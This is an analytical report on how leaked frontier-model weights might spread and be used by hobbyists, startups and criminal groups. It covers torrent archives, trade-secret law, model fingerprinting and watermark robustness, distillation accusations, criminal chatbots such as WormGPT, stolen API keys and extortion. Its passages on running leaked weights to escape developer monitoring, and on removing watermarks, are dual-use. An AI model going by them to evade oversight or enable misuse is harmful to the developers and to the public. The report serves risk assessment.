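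Every model in LibreAGI's catalogue must come from a public Hugging Face repository under Apache 2.0, MIT or Qwen's own licence. The torrent's files must match those in the repository, and staff review each submission. These rules exclude leaked models. The review is imperfect, since four entries were labelled Apache even though their original pages said that the base model's licence applied. But staff are much more likely to miss a mislabelled free model than a widely discussed stolen frontier model.

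The matching rule also protects users. Anyone who downloads from LibreAGI or Pirate Face can check the files for tampering by comparing them with the checksums on Hugging Face. A leaked model would have no official checksum unless its developer confirmed one. Downloaders would have to take a stranger's word that several hundred gigabytes of files were genuine, as they already must with the alleged Anthropic model that burner22 posted.

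Alvy (2026), in *LibreAGI, el arca de Noé de los modelos de inteligencia artificial*, named two similar archives, LLM Torrents and DrForbin, and argued that the collection as a whole would survive if some of the sites failed. LibreAGI publishes a signed catalogue from which another site could rebuild the same swarms if LibreAGI failed. llama.garden goes further and lets anyone publish a listing through a network of independent servers.

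These archives matter mainly because their members are learning to store models, check them and seed the ones with few copies, which would help a leaked model persist. Some of the archives have rules that would keep a leaked model out of their catalogues, but members could still seed it elsewhere.

### The dispute over open-weight models

Fear of a government ban gave people another reason to make copies in 2026. In July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Lawfare, a legal publication, relayed a report that leading AI companies or their allies were lobbying the Trump administration to ban open-weight models. The report came from a single unnamed source close to the administration.

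Dozens of technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed an open letter on 24 July urging the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were not among the first signers. OpenAI and Google joined within days, which left Anthropic as the one major company missing (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*).

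Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban. ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reported that he still wanted mandatory safety tests for all models, open and closed, and thought the use of open ones was hard to monitor. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reported that no general ban had followed by mid-October. The United States was relying on narrower measures, such as limits on what government agencies could buy.

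Some hobbyists had begun to prepare for restrictions on access to models. In *White house just restrict the access to Chatgpt 5.6*, a thread on Nvidia's forum for DGX Spark owners, one member expected Hugging Face to be restricted next and asked whether it was time for a "Piratebay for models". Another was downloading models to a home storage server that copied them to a second server elsewhere. The member who started the thread kept copies on portable hard drives and stored some of them at another location. Someone later posted that a torrent search site just for language models was online.

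Some other members asked why politics was cluttering up a technical forum, and one thought the government could not realistically restrict open models. Another liked the idea of a torrent site but advised using it only as a last resort, because some model files can run harmful code when a user opens them.

Most of the people who described their backups were protecting their own access, so the thread is better evidence that hobbyists will store large models than that they will seed them.

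The archives are less closely connected to the dispute. LibreAGI says that open models should outlive the places that host them, which would apply equally to a ban, a bankruptcy or a developer's change of mind. The Internet Archive first saved LibreAGI's site on 1 November 2026, a few months after the dispute began. That timing is consistent with the dispute having prompted the project, but developers had also been withdrawing models for their own reasons, and one forum member gave two recent examples from Microsoft.

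The dispute could make hobbyists either more or less willing to spread a leaked frontier model. Those who believe a company tried to take away their free models might enjoy spreading that company's models, and Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, would be an obvious target. But supporters of open-weight models might avoid a stolen frontier model, because spreading it would give people who want restrictions a new argument, and the companies that signed the letter would be unlikely to defend the hobbyists.

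### Why people might share it, or not

Repackagers already do much unpaid work for recognition. Users thank them, send requests and learn which accounts to trust, and LibreAGI and Pirate Face both keep some record of members' contributions. Being first to make a leaked frontier model usable would bring far more attention than repackaging another version of Qwen. But that attention would be dangerous to anyone who used a known name, and an anonymous release would not add to a repackager's existing reputation.

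Curiosity would attract many more people, but it leads mainly to downloading rather than redistribution. People who want to know how a closed model is built might need only the small configuration files, or a description from someone who has read them. Others might try the model for an evening and then delete it to free up space.

Protest is the motive most likely to make people keep sharing a leaked model, as it did with DeCSS. Miqu's users promised similar defiance, but they would find that promise much harder to keep if the model were a terabyte in size and its developer were determined to stop them.

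Uploaders face the most legal risk. In lawsuits over the books Meta used to train its models, a judge ruled that the training was fair use, but claims about distributing books over BitTorrent remained. Van der Sar reported in *Rightsholders Can’t Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta’s Seeding Defense* that Meta called uploading an unavoidable side effect of downloading. A hobbyist who deliberately seeded a leaked model for months could hardly use that argument.

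People can be led to delete files by a lawsuit that isn't against them. According to the rights holders' account in Van der Sar's *Ex-Meta Researcher Torrented Pirated Books Dataset*, a former Meta researcher testified that he had torrented a dataset containing pirated books and later deleted it "due to all this litigation". Meta disputes his account. BitTorrent also shows participants one another's internet addresses, so the developer of a leaked model could join the torrent and look for people to sue. Hobbyists who wanted only a capable model at home could avoid these legal risks by using a model released for free.

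### An estimate for 100,000 people

Suppose 100,000 people, about 1% of Ollama's monthly users, take a serious interest in a leaked trillion-parameter model. The percentages below are assumptions, and they span a wide range because no survey has measured them.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who would download and store 1 TB | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| People who store it | 2,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
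| Share of those who would seed it for months | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| Long-term seeders | 2 | 100 | 1,500 |
| Share of the 100,000 who could run a compressed copy at home | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| People who could run it at home | 100 | 500 | 2,000 |

Even in the low case, the file could persist. If the two seeders are each online half the time, independently of each other, the complete file is available 75% of the time. A patient downloader would eventually get it, as long as neither seeder gave up.

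The number of copies they could supply differs much more. Suppose each seeder uploads at 20 megabits per second while online and averages 10 over the whole day. The two seeders in the low case could send about 79 complete copies a year. The hundred in the middle case could send about 11 a day, and the 1,500 in the high case about 160 a day. The model would spread faster than this in the first weeks, while many people were still downloading it.

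Compressing the model to 500 GB would make it easier to store and send. If 15% of the 100,000 then stored it instead of 10%, and 1% of those still became long-term seeders, they could send about 32 copies a day, three times as many as before. But compression could not bring the model within reach of most hobbyists. A typical 8-billion-parameter model takes up 4 GB, or 32 billion bits. Fitting a trillion parameters into that space would leave about one bit for every thirty parameters.

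The figures for running the model leave out people who would rent hardware. Eight data-centre chips with 80 GB of memory each could hold the compressed weights. One such chip cost $2 an hour to rent in 2023, so eight would cost $16 an hour. Many of the 10,000 people who stored the model in the middle case could afford to rent them for an evening. They would first have to upload 500 GB to the rental company, which would take more than two days at 20 megabits per second, and the company might notice what they were running.

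The share of people willing to seed is the least certain number in the table and the one legal threats would affect most. If lawsuits drove away 90 of the 100 seeders in the middle case, the remaining ten could still supply the file 99.9% of the time, provided they were online independently of one another, but they could send only about one copy a day. Lawsuits against hobbyists could therefore greatly slow a leaked model's spread among them without making it disappear.

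## Would companies build on a leaked model when free ones are close behind?

Few companies with customers and bank accounts in the United States or Europe would put a leaked model into a product. A company can afford hardware that most hobbyists cannot, but it is also easier to sue. In December 2026 it could also legally download free models that were three to six months behind the best closed ones. The most likely exceptions are companies that need an ability no free model has and companies that the developer cannot easily sue.

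### Four ways to get a model

A startup that wants to sell an AI assistant to other businesses could pay for access to a closed model, use an open-weight model on its own machines or through a hosting company, or run leaked weights. It could also train an open-weight model to imitate a closed one, using the closed model's answers to many prompts (distillation).

Developers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million tokens sent to it and $10 per million it writes, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Amazon released the weights of Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December 2026. It charges customers $1 per million tokens sent and $3 per million written to run the model for them (Paul, 2026, *Amazon launches Ergo, a cost-effective open-weights AI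 model built for “real-world work”*). A startup that sends 10 billion tokens a month and gets 2 billion back would pay about $80,000 for Opus 5.5, $40,000 for Kimi or $16,000 for Ergo.

Leaked weights carry no fee, but the startup has to run them itself. Renting a set of eight chips to run a compressed trillion-parameter model costs about $11,700 a month at the 2023 price of $16 an hour for the set. If the startup needs three sets to handle busy hours, which is a guess, it pays about $35,000 a month plus the wages of the engineers who maintain them. That is less than half the price of Opus 5.5 but more than twice the price of Ergo. Amazon can keep its chips busy by sharing them among many customers, but no reputable host would run stolen weights that way.

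| Option | Cost in this example | Capability | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for Opus 5.5 | $80,000 a month | Close to the best available | Developer may close the account |
| Open-weight model through a host | $16,000 to $40,000 a month | Three to six months behind | Breaking the licence |
| Imitate a closed model | About $40,000 for a million long answers, plus training and running costs | Good at the tasks it copied, weaker elsewhere | Breaking the developer's terms |
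| Run leaked weights | $35,000 a month, plus engineers | That of the leaked model, with no updates | Trade secret and perhaps copyright claims |

A startup that finds Opus 5.5 too expensive can also choose a cheaper closed model. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, found that Opus 5.5 at the highest effort setting scored 58 on its main index and cost $10.04 per task. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 and cost $1.27 per task.

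Gupta writes in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* that some businesses accept higher costs to run Ergo themselves so that their data stays on their premises. Like hobbyists, they can already get this privacy from an open-weight model.

### How far behind the free models are

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models on 3 December 2026, and Ergo 177 days behind. He counted from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached each model's score on an index that combines many tests. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By this measure, the gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

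The research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, slightly more than the three months it had found for 2023 to 2025. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the older closed model was not significantly better, given the uncertainty in both scores. When it required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the gap rose to six months. Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions and closed developers don't always release their best models.

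The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the choice of tests. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index and Opus 5.5 scored 58. A few days later, Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests, so that tests with private questions or answers made up 60% of the index. Kimi's score fell to 46 while Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, which widened the gap from 3 points to 12 although neither model had changed. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also estimated that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

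Amazon (2026) published scores for Ergo and its rivals, including Mistral Large 4 and Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2. Amazon ran many of the tests itself, and the test of long coding projects is its own and private.

| Test (higher is better) | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mistral Large 4 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, software engineering | 74.2 | 77.9 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA, office work | 70.0 | 73.3 | 57.8 | 76.4 |
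| Terminal-Bench 4.0, coding | 46.2 | 63.3 | 30.1 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 3.1 | 70.2 |
| Ultra Long Horizon, Amazon's own | 20.5 | 13.1 | 7.5 | 72.6 |

A startup that automates office work would gain about three points by replacing Kimi with a stolen copy of Fable 5.2, but one that sells help with scientific research would double its score. For most commercial work, the free models are already good enough to sell. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, another Chinese model, could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

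Even a large advantage would not last. A leaked model stays ahead of the free ones for roughly

gap − age of the model when it leaks − time needed to set it up.

If free models are four months behind, a startup that gets a leaked model two months after its release and takes a month to set it up has a one-month lead. A model stolen before its release would give a longer lead. In the United States, though, the developer has three years to sue after it discovers the misuse.

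### Trade secrets, copyright and contracts

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The weights of a closed model fit that description well. Under the U.S. Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company that didn't steal a secret can still be liable if it acquires or uses the secret when it knows, or has reason to know, that somebody obtained it improperly. A European Union directive from the same year has a similar rule and also covers products that benefit significantly from the secret.

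A frontier leak would be widely reported, so a startup running the weights could hardly claim not to know where they came from. If a supplier had deceived it, it could no longer claim ignorance once the developer notified it. An American court could order the startup to stop using the model, compensate the developer for its losses, and hand over any further gains from the misuse. If the misuse was wilful and malicious, the court could add damages of up to twice that amount. Knowingly buying or possessing a stolen trade secret can also be a federal crime.

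A startup's best defence is that the weights are no longer secret. The California Court of Appeal accepted this argument for DeCSS, and a startup that waited until copies were widespread could try it. But a court could decide that weights few people have, and fewer can run, are not generally known. The defence would also be weakest for a company that started in the first days after the leak, when the model was worth most.

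Copyright in model weights is less certain. The rule that a work must have a human author could weaken Anthropic's claim to Claude Code, and it is a bigger obstacle for weights because software sets each number automatically during training. A developer could answer that its engineers chose the data, the design and the training methods. Meta and Anlatan sent takedown notices as if they owned copyright in their weights, but no court appears to have settled the question.

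Whether copyright protects model weights would matter most to hosts and customers. The American takedown procedure covers only copyright, so if weights aren't protected, a developer might need a court order to make an unwilling host remove them. Because copyright infringement doesn't depend on knowledge, a customer who installs a startup's copy of protected weights also infringes, even without knowing they were leaked.

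Downloading leaked weights from a torrent doesn't bind anyone to a contract with the model's developer, but many startups are already customers of that developer and could lose their accounts. Open-weight licences are easy to comply with by comparison. Ergo's licence allows commercial use, changes and redistribution if users follow Amazon's acceptable-use policy. Mistral Large 4 is free until a company sells hosting of the model (Cornelißen, 2026, *Mistral Large 4*).

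### Customers, investors and buyers

Business customers often require a supplier to promise that it has the right to use everything in its product and that it will cover their costs if somebody sues. Investors ask for similar promises, and a company buying a startup would also have its lawyers and engineers inspect the product. The founders of a startup using a leaked model would have to lie to all of them, and could then be personally sued for fraud.

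Uber's 2016 purchase of the self-driving truck company Otto shows the legal risk of buying a company that may hold another company's secrets. Otto's co-founder, Anthony Levandowski, had downloaded about 14,000 files from Google's self-driving car project before leaving. The project, by then a separate company called Waymo, sued Uber. In 2018 Uber settled for shares worth about $245 million, although it denied using Waymo's secrets and there was no finding that it had.

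Founders with little money might not be deterred by damages they could never pay. They could build an impressive demonstration with a leaked model and plan to replace the model later. However, most startups that do well need investment or a sale, and every engineer who set up the servers would know where the model came from.

### Recognising a model inside a product

A developer that suspects a product of using its model can look for a fingerprint, a feature that identifies the model. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, divide fingerprints into two kinds. An intrinsic fingerprint is something the model already has, such as patterns in its weights or the way it answers a chosen set of questions. An invasive fingerprint, also called a model watermark, is one the developer adds, such as a code hidden in the weights or a secret prompt that the developer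 has trained the model to answer in an odd way. Text watermarks instead mark what a model writes, mainly so that the text can be traced.

Secret prompts are useful because the developer can test them as an ordinary customer. Suppose it has trained ten into its model, and an unrelated model would give each expected answer by chance one time in a hundred. The startup has trained the model further, and only six of the ten still work. If the prompts are independent, the chance of an unrelated model matching at least six is about

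210 × 0.01⁶ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or one in five billion, where 210 is the number of ways to choose six prompts from ten. Partial damage to a watermark therefore doesn't make it useless.

The calculation assumes that the developer can send its prompts to the model, but a product that only sorts invoices may never pass them on. Xu and colleagues say that a good fingerprint should survive further training, merging and the removal of parts of the model, be hard for others to find, and not appear in unrelated models. Few real disputes have tested how well any method meets all these conditions. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that users can remove labelling mechanisms built into weights, although they were writing about labels for AI-generated content.

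Accidental evidence of copying can be just as convincing. In 2024 the makers of Llama3-V, a model that could read images, withdrew it after people noticed that it resembled a Chinese model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Llama3-V could read a rare ancient Chinese script, which the Chinese team had taught its model from unpublished data, and it made the same mistakes as the Chinese model.

Fingerprints can also lead to disputes. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared patterns in the weights of a Huawei model with those of Alibaba's Qwen and alleged that Huawei had copied Qwen. Huawei denied this and said it had not further trained another company's model to make its own. Anyone could examine the weights because both models were public. The developer of a leaked model would usually see only the answers from a suspected product until a court ordered the company selling it to hand over the weights.

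Similar answers are weaker evidence than similar weights that a company built on a leaked model, because a model trained on Claude's answers may also sound like Claude and even use its name. A fingerprint can give a developer enough evidence to sue, but an employee who reports the company may be a bigger danger to it.

### The replacements for LLaMA

Companies had a chance to build on LLaMA's leaked weights in March 2023. Meta's licence ruled out commercial use, and several companies and research groups made replacements that any business could use.

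Together, a company that rents out computing power, led the RedPajama project, which rebuilt LLaMA's training data from Meta's published description and released about 1.2 trillion tokens of text that April. Two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used that data to train OpenLLaMA from scratch. In May the startup MosaicML released MPT-7B, which it said matched the smallest LLaMA and cost about $200,000 to train.

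Databricks, a data company, went further to avoid legal trouble. It had trained its first chatbot, Dolly, on answers written by an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's terms forbade using such answers to build competitors. Databricks employees then wrote 15,000 new examples to train Dolly 2.0, which businesses could use freely. In June the company agreed to buy the startup MosaicML for $1.3 billion. A startup built on leaked LLaMA weights would have been much harder to sell.

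These companies spent money to avoid using a model they could have downloaded in an afternoon. Others may have used LLaMA quietly, since they had no reason to announce it. The smallest LLaMA was also cheap to replace, while few companies could train a rival to a 2026 frontier model. But they don't need to, because Amazon, Moonshot and Mistral have already paid for models they can use.

Customers who dislike refusals also have legal options. Venice.ai sells subscriptions to a private chatbot with a choice of models, including Venice Uncensored, a modified Mistral model. Mistral had released the original under the Apache 2.0 licence, so Venice.ai could sell access openly.

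### Training on rivals' outputs

A company that wants some of a closed model's abilities can also imitate it without having its weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Earlier that month, OpenAI had told American lawmakers that DeepSeek was still trying to copy its models.

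The three companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment on Anthropic's accusation. DeepSeek had answered a similar charge in 2025, in material published with its *Nature* paper on R1. It said it had not deliberately trained R1's base model on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. That explanation is plausible for web data, but it doesn't apply to Anthropic's later claim about fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's figures come from its own records and don't show how much the exchanges improved anyone's model.

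If the accusations are true, some well-funded companies will break a rival's terms of service to catch up, but that doesn't mean they would also run stolen weights. A company that trains on a rival's outputs has its own model, which it can publish and sell. The rival has to rely mostly on its terms of service, since a model's answers usually have no human author and copyright is therefore of little help. A company that sells access to stolen weights, however, has the developer's own property on its servers.

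*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style well enough to impress human raters, but improved little on tasks those answers did not cover. Leaked weights would remove some obstacles to imitation. A company could ask the model as many questions as its hardware allowed, without risking its account, and see the probability the model gave to every possible next word. It could then delete the weights and sell only the new model. This would still be misuse of a trade secret, but comparing the two models' weights might not reveal it. Imitation may therefore be the most tempting way for a company to use a leak.

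### When there is no free equivalent

Some closed models have abilities that free ones lack, most clearly in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen. It estimated that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it had tested, was four to seven months behind. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, called GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in October.

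A six-month lead matters more in security than in office software, because a company with the better model can find flaws that others miss. A firm that tests banks' defences might badly want a model that Anthropic had refused to give it. But it would be among the firms with the most to lose, since banks check their suppliers carefully. If it used a leaked model, it would probably do so privately, to find flaws that its staff could report as their own, and outsiders would have no way to send the model test prompts.

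Other companies might turn to a leaked model because they cannot buy access. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese ones, wherever they operate, so these companies have no Anthropic account to lose by using a leaked model. But fear of being cut off also creates demand for legal alternatives. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral was selling Large 4 to businesses with this worry. These businesses were willing to consider it even though its preview had scored below several Chinese models in independent tests, as Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*.

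### Companies beyond the courts' reach

Being based abroad protects a company only if it does little business where the developer can sue. Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, hired engineers from its American rival Motorola who brought thousands of confidential files with them. In 2024 a US appeals court upheld about $407 million in damages under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, including for sales outside the United States. Those sales counted because Hytera had marketed the radios in America. The large Chinese AI companies also want foreign customers, and MiniMax and Z.ai, the maker of the GLM models, have been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026. These companies would have much to lose by selling a model that everyone knew was stolen.

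A small hosting service with anonymous owners, in a country that rarely enforces foreign judgments, would have much less to lose. It could run the leaked model on its own machines and charge customers by the token, perhaps in cryptocurrency. Tse and colleagues point out that running the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which keeps many people from misusing them. The service's customers would need only a web browser, so it could greatly increase the number of people using the leaked model without adding any downloadable copies.

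The service would still have to buy or rent advanced chips and find a way to take payments, and a cloud company could close its account after one complaint. It would also have to persuade customers to send their data to people they cannot identify or sue. For ordinary work, those customers could use Ergo or Kimi from a reputable host for a few dollars per million tokens. So the service's best customers would be people who want something they can't get from the free models or the developer.

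Neither kind of company has much reason to help others get the weights. A startup that secretly uses a leaked model would draw attention to itself by seeding it, and a hosting service that did so would be giving its product to competitors. If the leak is already public, they can download it and leave the seeding to volunteers. Companies that bought the weights privately have a commercial reason to keep them from others.

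## What would criminal groups want with a leaked model?

Most criminals would want to use a leaked frontier model or sell access to it, and neither gives them much reason to share the weights publicly. The criminal most likely to put the weights online is a thief who has failed to get paid. Many criminals already get AI that is good enough for their work by paying for ordinary accounts, stealing other people's or downloading open-weight models.

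### What the criminal chatbots ran on

In 2023 criminals began selling chatbots such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums and found 14 of these services. It also found 198 malicious chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two legitimate websites where anyone can build a chatbot. The chatbots wrote malicious code, phishing emails (which trick people into giving away passwords) and scam websites.

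Many of these products were ordinary commercial models under another name. The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services and paid for seven of those. BadGPT and XXXGPT used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Evil-GPT and WolfGPT used older OpenAI models. FreedomGPT appeared to use an altered version of Meta's Llama 2. The chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and one open-weight model.

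Prices ranged from $5 to $199. The researchers traced cryptocurrency payments and found that WormGPT had taken $28,325 in less than two months. They say the payments matched its prices, but the 57 made in Ethereum averaged $27, well below the €109 a month that WormGPT advertised. When the researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and another service, they received nothing. Some of WormGPT's income may therefore have come from customers its sellers cheated.

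Sellers who relied on OpenAI could also lose their product suddenly. Three of the nine services stopped working after OpenAI retired older models in January 2024, and the websites of two more had shut down by that March. A seller with leaked weights would not depend on the developer to keep the model available.

Other services used open-weight models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced how models on Hugging Face derived from one another and classified 11,598 as uncensored. Three quarters of these were compressed copies. The category is broad enough to include Mistral's first open-weight model, which had no safety training and was downloaded more than 19 million times. Most people who downloaded it were probably not criminals.

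The same researchers found 52 websites that ran on uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. The most common model had only 13 billion parameters. On GitHub, they judged 14 of 229 programs (6%) malicious, far below the 25% that 10a Labs later reported.

Some customers paid extra for better models. Muah.AI, a role-play site with more than 14,000 active users, charged $19.99 to $99.99 a month, and the more expensive memberships included GPT-4o. Nearly half of the 52 websites used a model whose licence prohibited commercial use, so their operators might not mind that a leaked model was unauthorised.

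### Stolen accounts

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) report in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that criminals still mostly use mainstream AI products. They studied a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. AI had helped most with work that criminals had already automated, such as running fake social media accounts. Beginners got little from AI coding tools because they could already copy ready-made scripts. The researchers also found encouraging evidence that developers' safeguards limit misuse.

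Sellers still advertise special criminal models, but some of their claims are false. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reported that Xanthorox, which its sellers promoted as a custom criminal AI, ran on public models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes much more capable criminals who used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026 to break into companies and copy their data, often with little human help. Several used stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a customer's account. The thief can sell the key or run attacks at the customer's expense, and investigators see the activity under the customer's name. Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks. A political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

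These accounts differ partly because they cover different people. Hughes and colleagues studied the forums and left out organised crime groups and states, while Anthropic chose its most notable cases. Anthropic also sees only how people use its own models, so its report can't show how often criminals use open-weight ones.

Demand for stolen accounts is growing. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reported that Google had found the average price of these accounts on underground markets more than doubled during the year.

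At least one criminal has tried to get a model before its release. A Russian-speaking attacker who had previously robbed hotel-booking and payment companies attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. According to Anthropic, the attacker tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

### What a leaked model would add

If criminals ran a leaked model themselves, its developer could not ban them, read what they typed or give their records to the police. These advantages matter less while stolen keys to hosted models are easy to replace. Greater capability would be a stronger reason to want a leaked model. Anthropic found no one using its Fable or Mythos models for hacking and said the models' safeguards greatly limit harmful use. A criminal with the weights of such a model could use its hacking abilities without the developer's monitoring.

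Running the model would be expensive, though. Suppose a group sends a model 200 million tokens a month and gets 40 million back. The table uses the prices from the comparison of companies' options.

| Source | Cost per month | Who could cut the group off |
|---|---|---|
| Paid account for Claude Opus 5.5 | $1,600 | Anthropic |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at Moonshot's price | $800 | Moonshot |
| Stolen account | Probably less than $1,600 | The developer or the account's owner |
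| Leaked trillion-parameter model on rented chips | $11,700 | The company renting out the chips |

Renting chips for a month would be cheaper than paying Anthropic's full price only if the group used about seven times as many tokens. Renting them for ten hours would cost $160, which might be worthwhile for one attack that no other model could carry out.

Some attackers avoid renting computers by using other people's. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) described an attacker who started up powerful graphics chips on a victim's cloud account. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) reported that criminals also ran an unauthorised job in October on development machines at Fireworks, a company that hosts AI models. Hijacked chips could make a leaked model almost free to run, but only until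 the owner noticed the bill or the extra activity.

### The thief who wants to be paid

Extortionists publish very large files when a victim refuses to pay. In December 2023, after demanding 50 bitcoins (then worth about $2 million), a group called Rhysida published about 1.67 terabytes of data from Insomniac Games, the studio behind *Marvel's Spider-Man*. More recently, ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company and, according to Anthropic, put it on a public website to make the company pay. The size of a frontier model's weights would not stop groups like these from publishing them.

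Criminals have also begun to hold AI models for ransom. In the second quarter of 2026, Google's investigators worked on several extortion cases in which attackers had taken models, source code or prompts. In one case, SiliconANGLE reported, the attackers threatened to publish a healthcare company's drug research and its own AI model. Hobbyists would probably have little interest in that model, but the same threat against a frontier developer would be far more serious.

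Other thieves look for a buyer first. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reported that the group TeamPCP wanted about $25,000 for some 5 GB of Mistral's code and would release it free if nobody bought it. Mistral said its core systems were unaffected. According to CPO Magazine, TeamPCP also offered code from GitHub for at least $50,000. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the hacking group Lapsus$ then joined that sale and the price rose to $95,000. The sellers said they were not interested in a ransom and would leak the code for free if they found no buyer.

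A threat like this puts pressure on buyers, and carrying it out makes the next one more believable. But publishing also ends any chance of a later sale. A thief who cares only about money will publish when

*R* > *qV*,

where *R* is what the thief gains from publishing, mostly a more frightening reputation, *q* is the chance of still finding a buyer, and *V* is the price that buyer would pay. With a 10% chance of selling the GitHub code for $95,000, waiting is worth $9,500, and a group that lives by extortion might well value its reputation more highly. If a frontier model could fetch $50 million, which is a guess, the same chance would be worth $5 million. The thief would have good reason to wait.

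That reason weakens as free models improve. If the price falls to $1 million within a year and the chance of a sale drops to 2%, waiting is worth only $20,000. The weights might therefore reach the public late, as the *Grand Theft Auto V* code did after months of private trading. A thief who expected to be arrested, or who had quarrelled with a partner, might publish much sooner.

If the developer paid, it could not check that the thief had deleted every copy, but if it refused, the thief might publish the weights to frighten the next victim. The thief could prove possession by sharing a few gigabytes of the weights, which the developer could recognise but nobody else could use. Lapsus$ used samples in this way after a theft from the AI company Mercor. Fortune (2026) reported that the group published some internal messages and videos while claiming to have as much as four terabytes of data.

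A private buyer would probably want to ask the model some questions before paying. A fraudster could fake this test by secretly passing the questions to the developer's own service. This would not work for an unreleased model, which the fraudster could not reach through that service.

Criminals can extort a model's owner without putting the weights online. *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) describes malware built to destroy a victim's model files. An attacker who uses it gains power over the owner by taking the model away.

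### Sellers of access and their customers

A criminal could also run the leaked model and charge others to use it. Customers in this market usually prefer a service to a tool they must set up themselves, according to Hughes and colleagues. A service suits a model that needs eight data-centre chips. At WormGPT's price of €109 a month, a seller would need about 100 subscribers to cover the rent on eight chips. WormGPT took in about $16,000 a month on average, so a service of the same size could pay the rent and have about $4,000 left each month.

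Such a seller would want to be the only one with the weights, because they have the exclusive value described at the start. If the weights were already public, the seller could still charge for the chips and the convenience, but seeding the weights would only help competitors, as it would for any hosting service.

Subscribers would never have a copy to share. Criminals who downloaded the weights could seed them, but they would gain nothing, and the police might be watching the swarm.

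Some forum users give help away for free. In their study of uncensored models, Lin and colleagues found 32 relevant listings on three criminal forums. Twenty advertised a product, and in the other twelve, experienced users explained how to set up a free model at home. Giving advice takes little effort and can earn respect from other members. Users like these would probably tell others where to find a leaked model, which would help it spread even if they never uploaded it themselves.

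### Leaks as bait

Fraudsters can profit from a leak without having the files. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* described how criminals began offering malware as "leaked Claude Code" within 24 hours of the real leak. They set up GitHub pages that promised the source code with extra features unlocked, and some appeared near the top of Google's results. Anyone who opened the download installed one program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets and another that let the criminals send traffic through the victim's computer.

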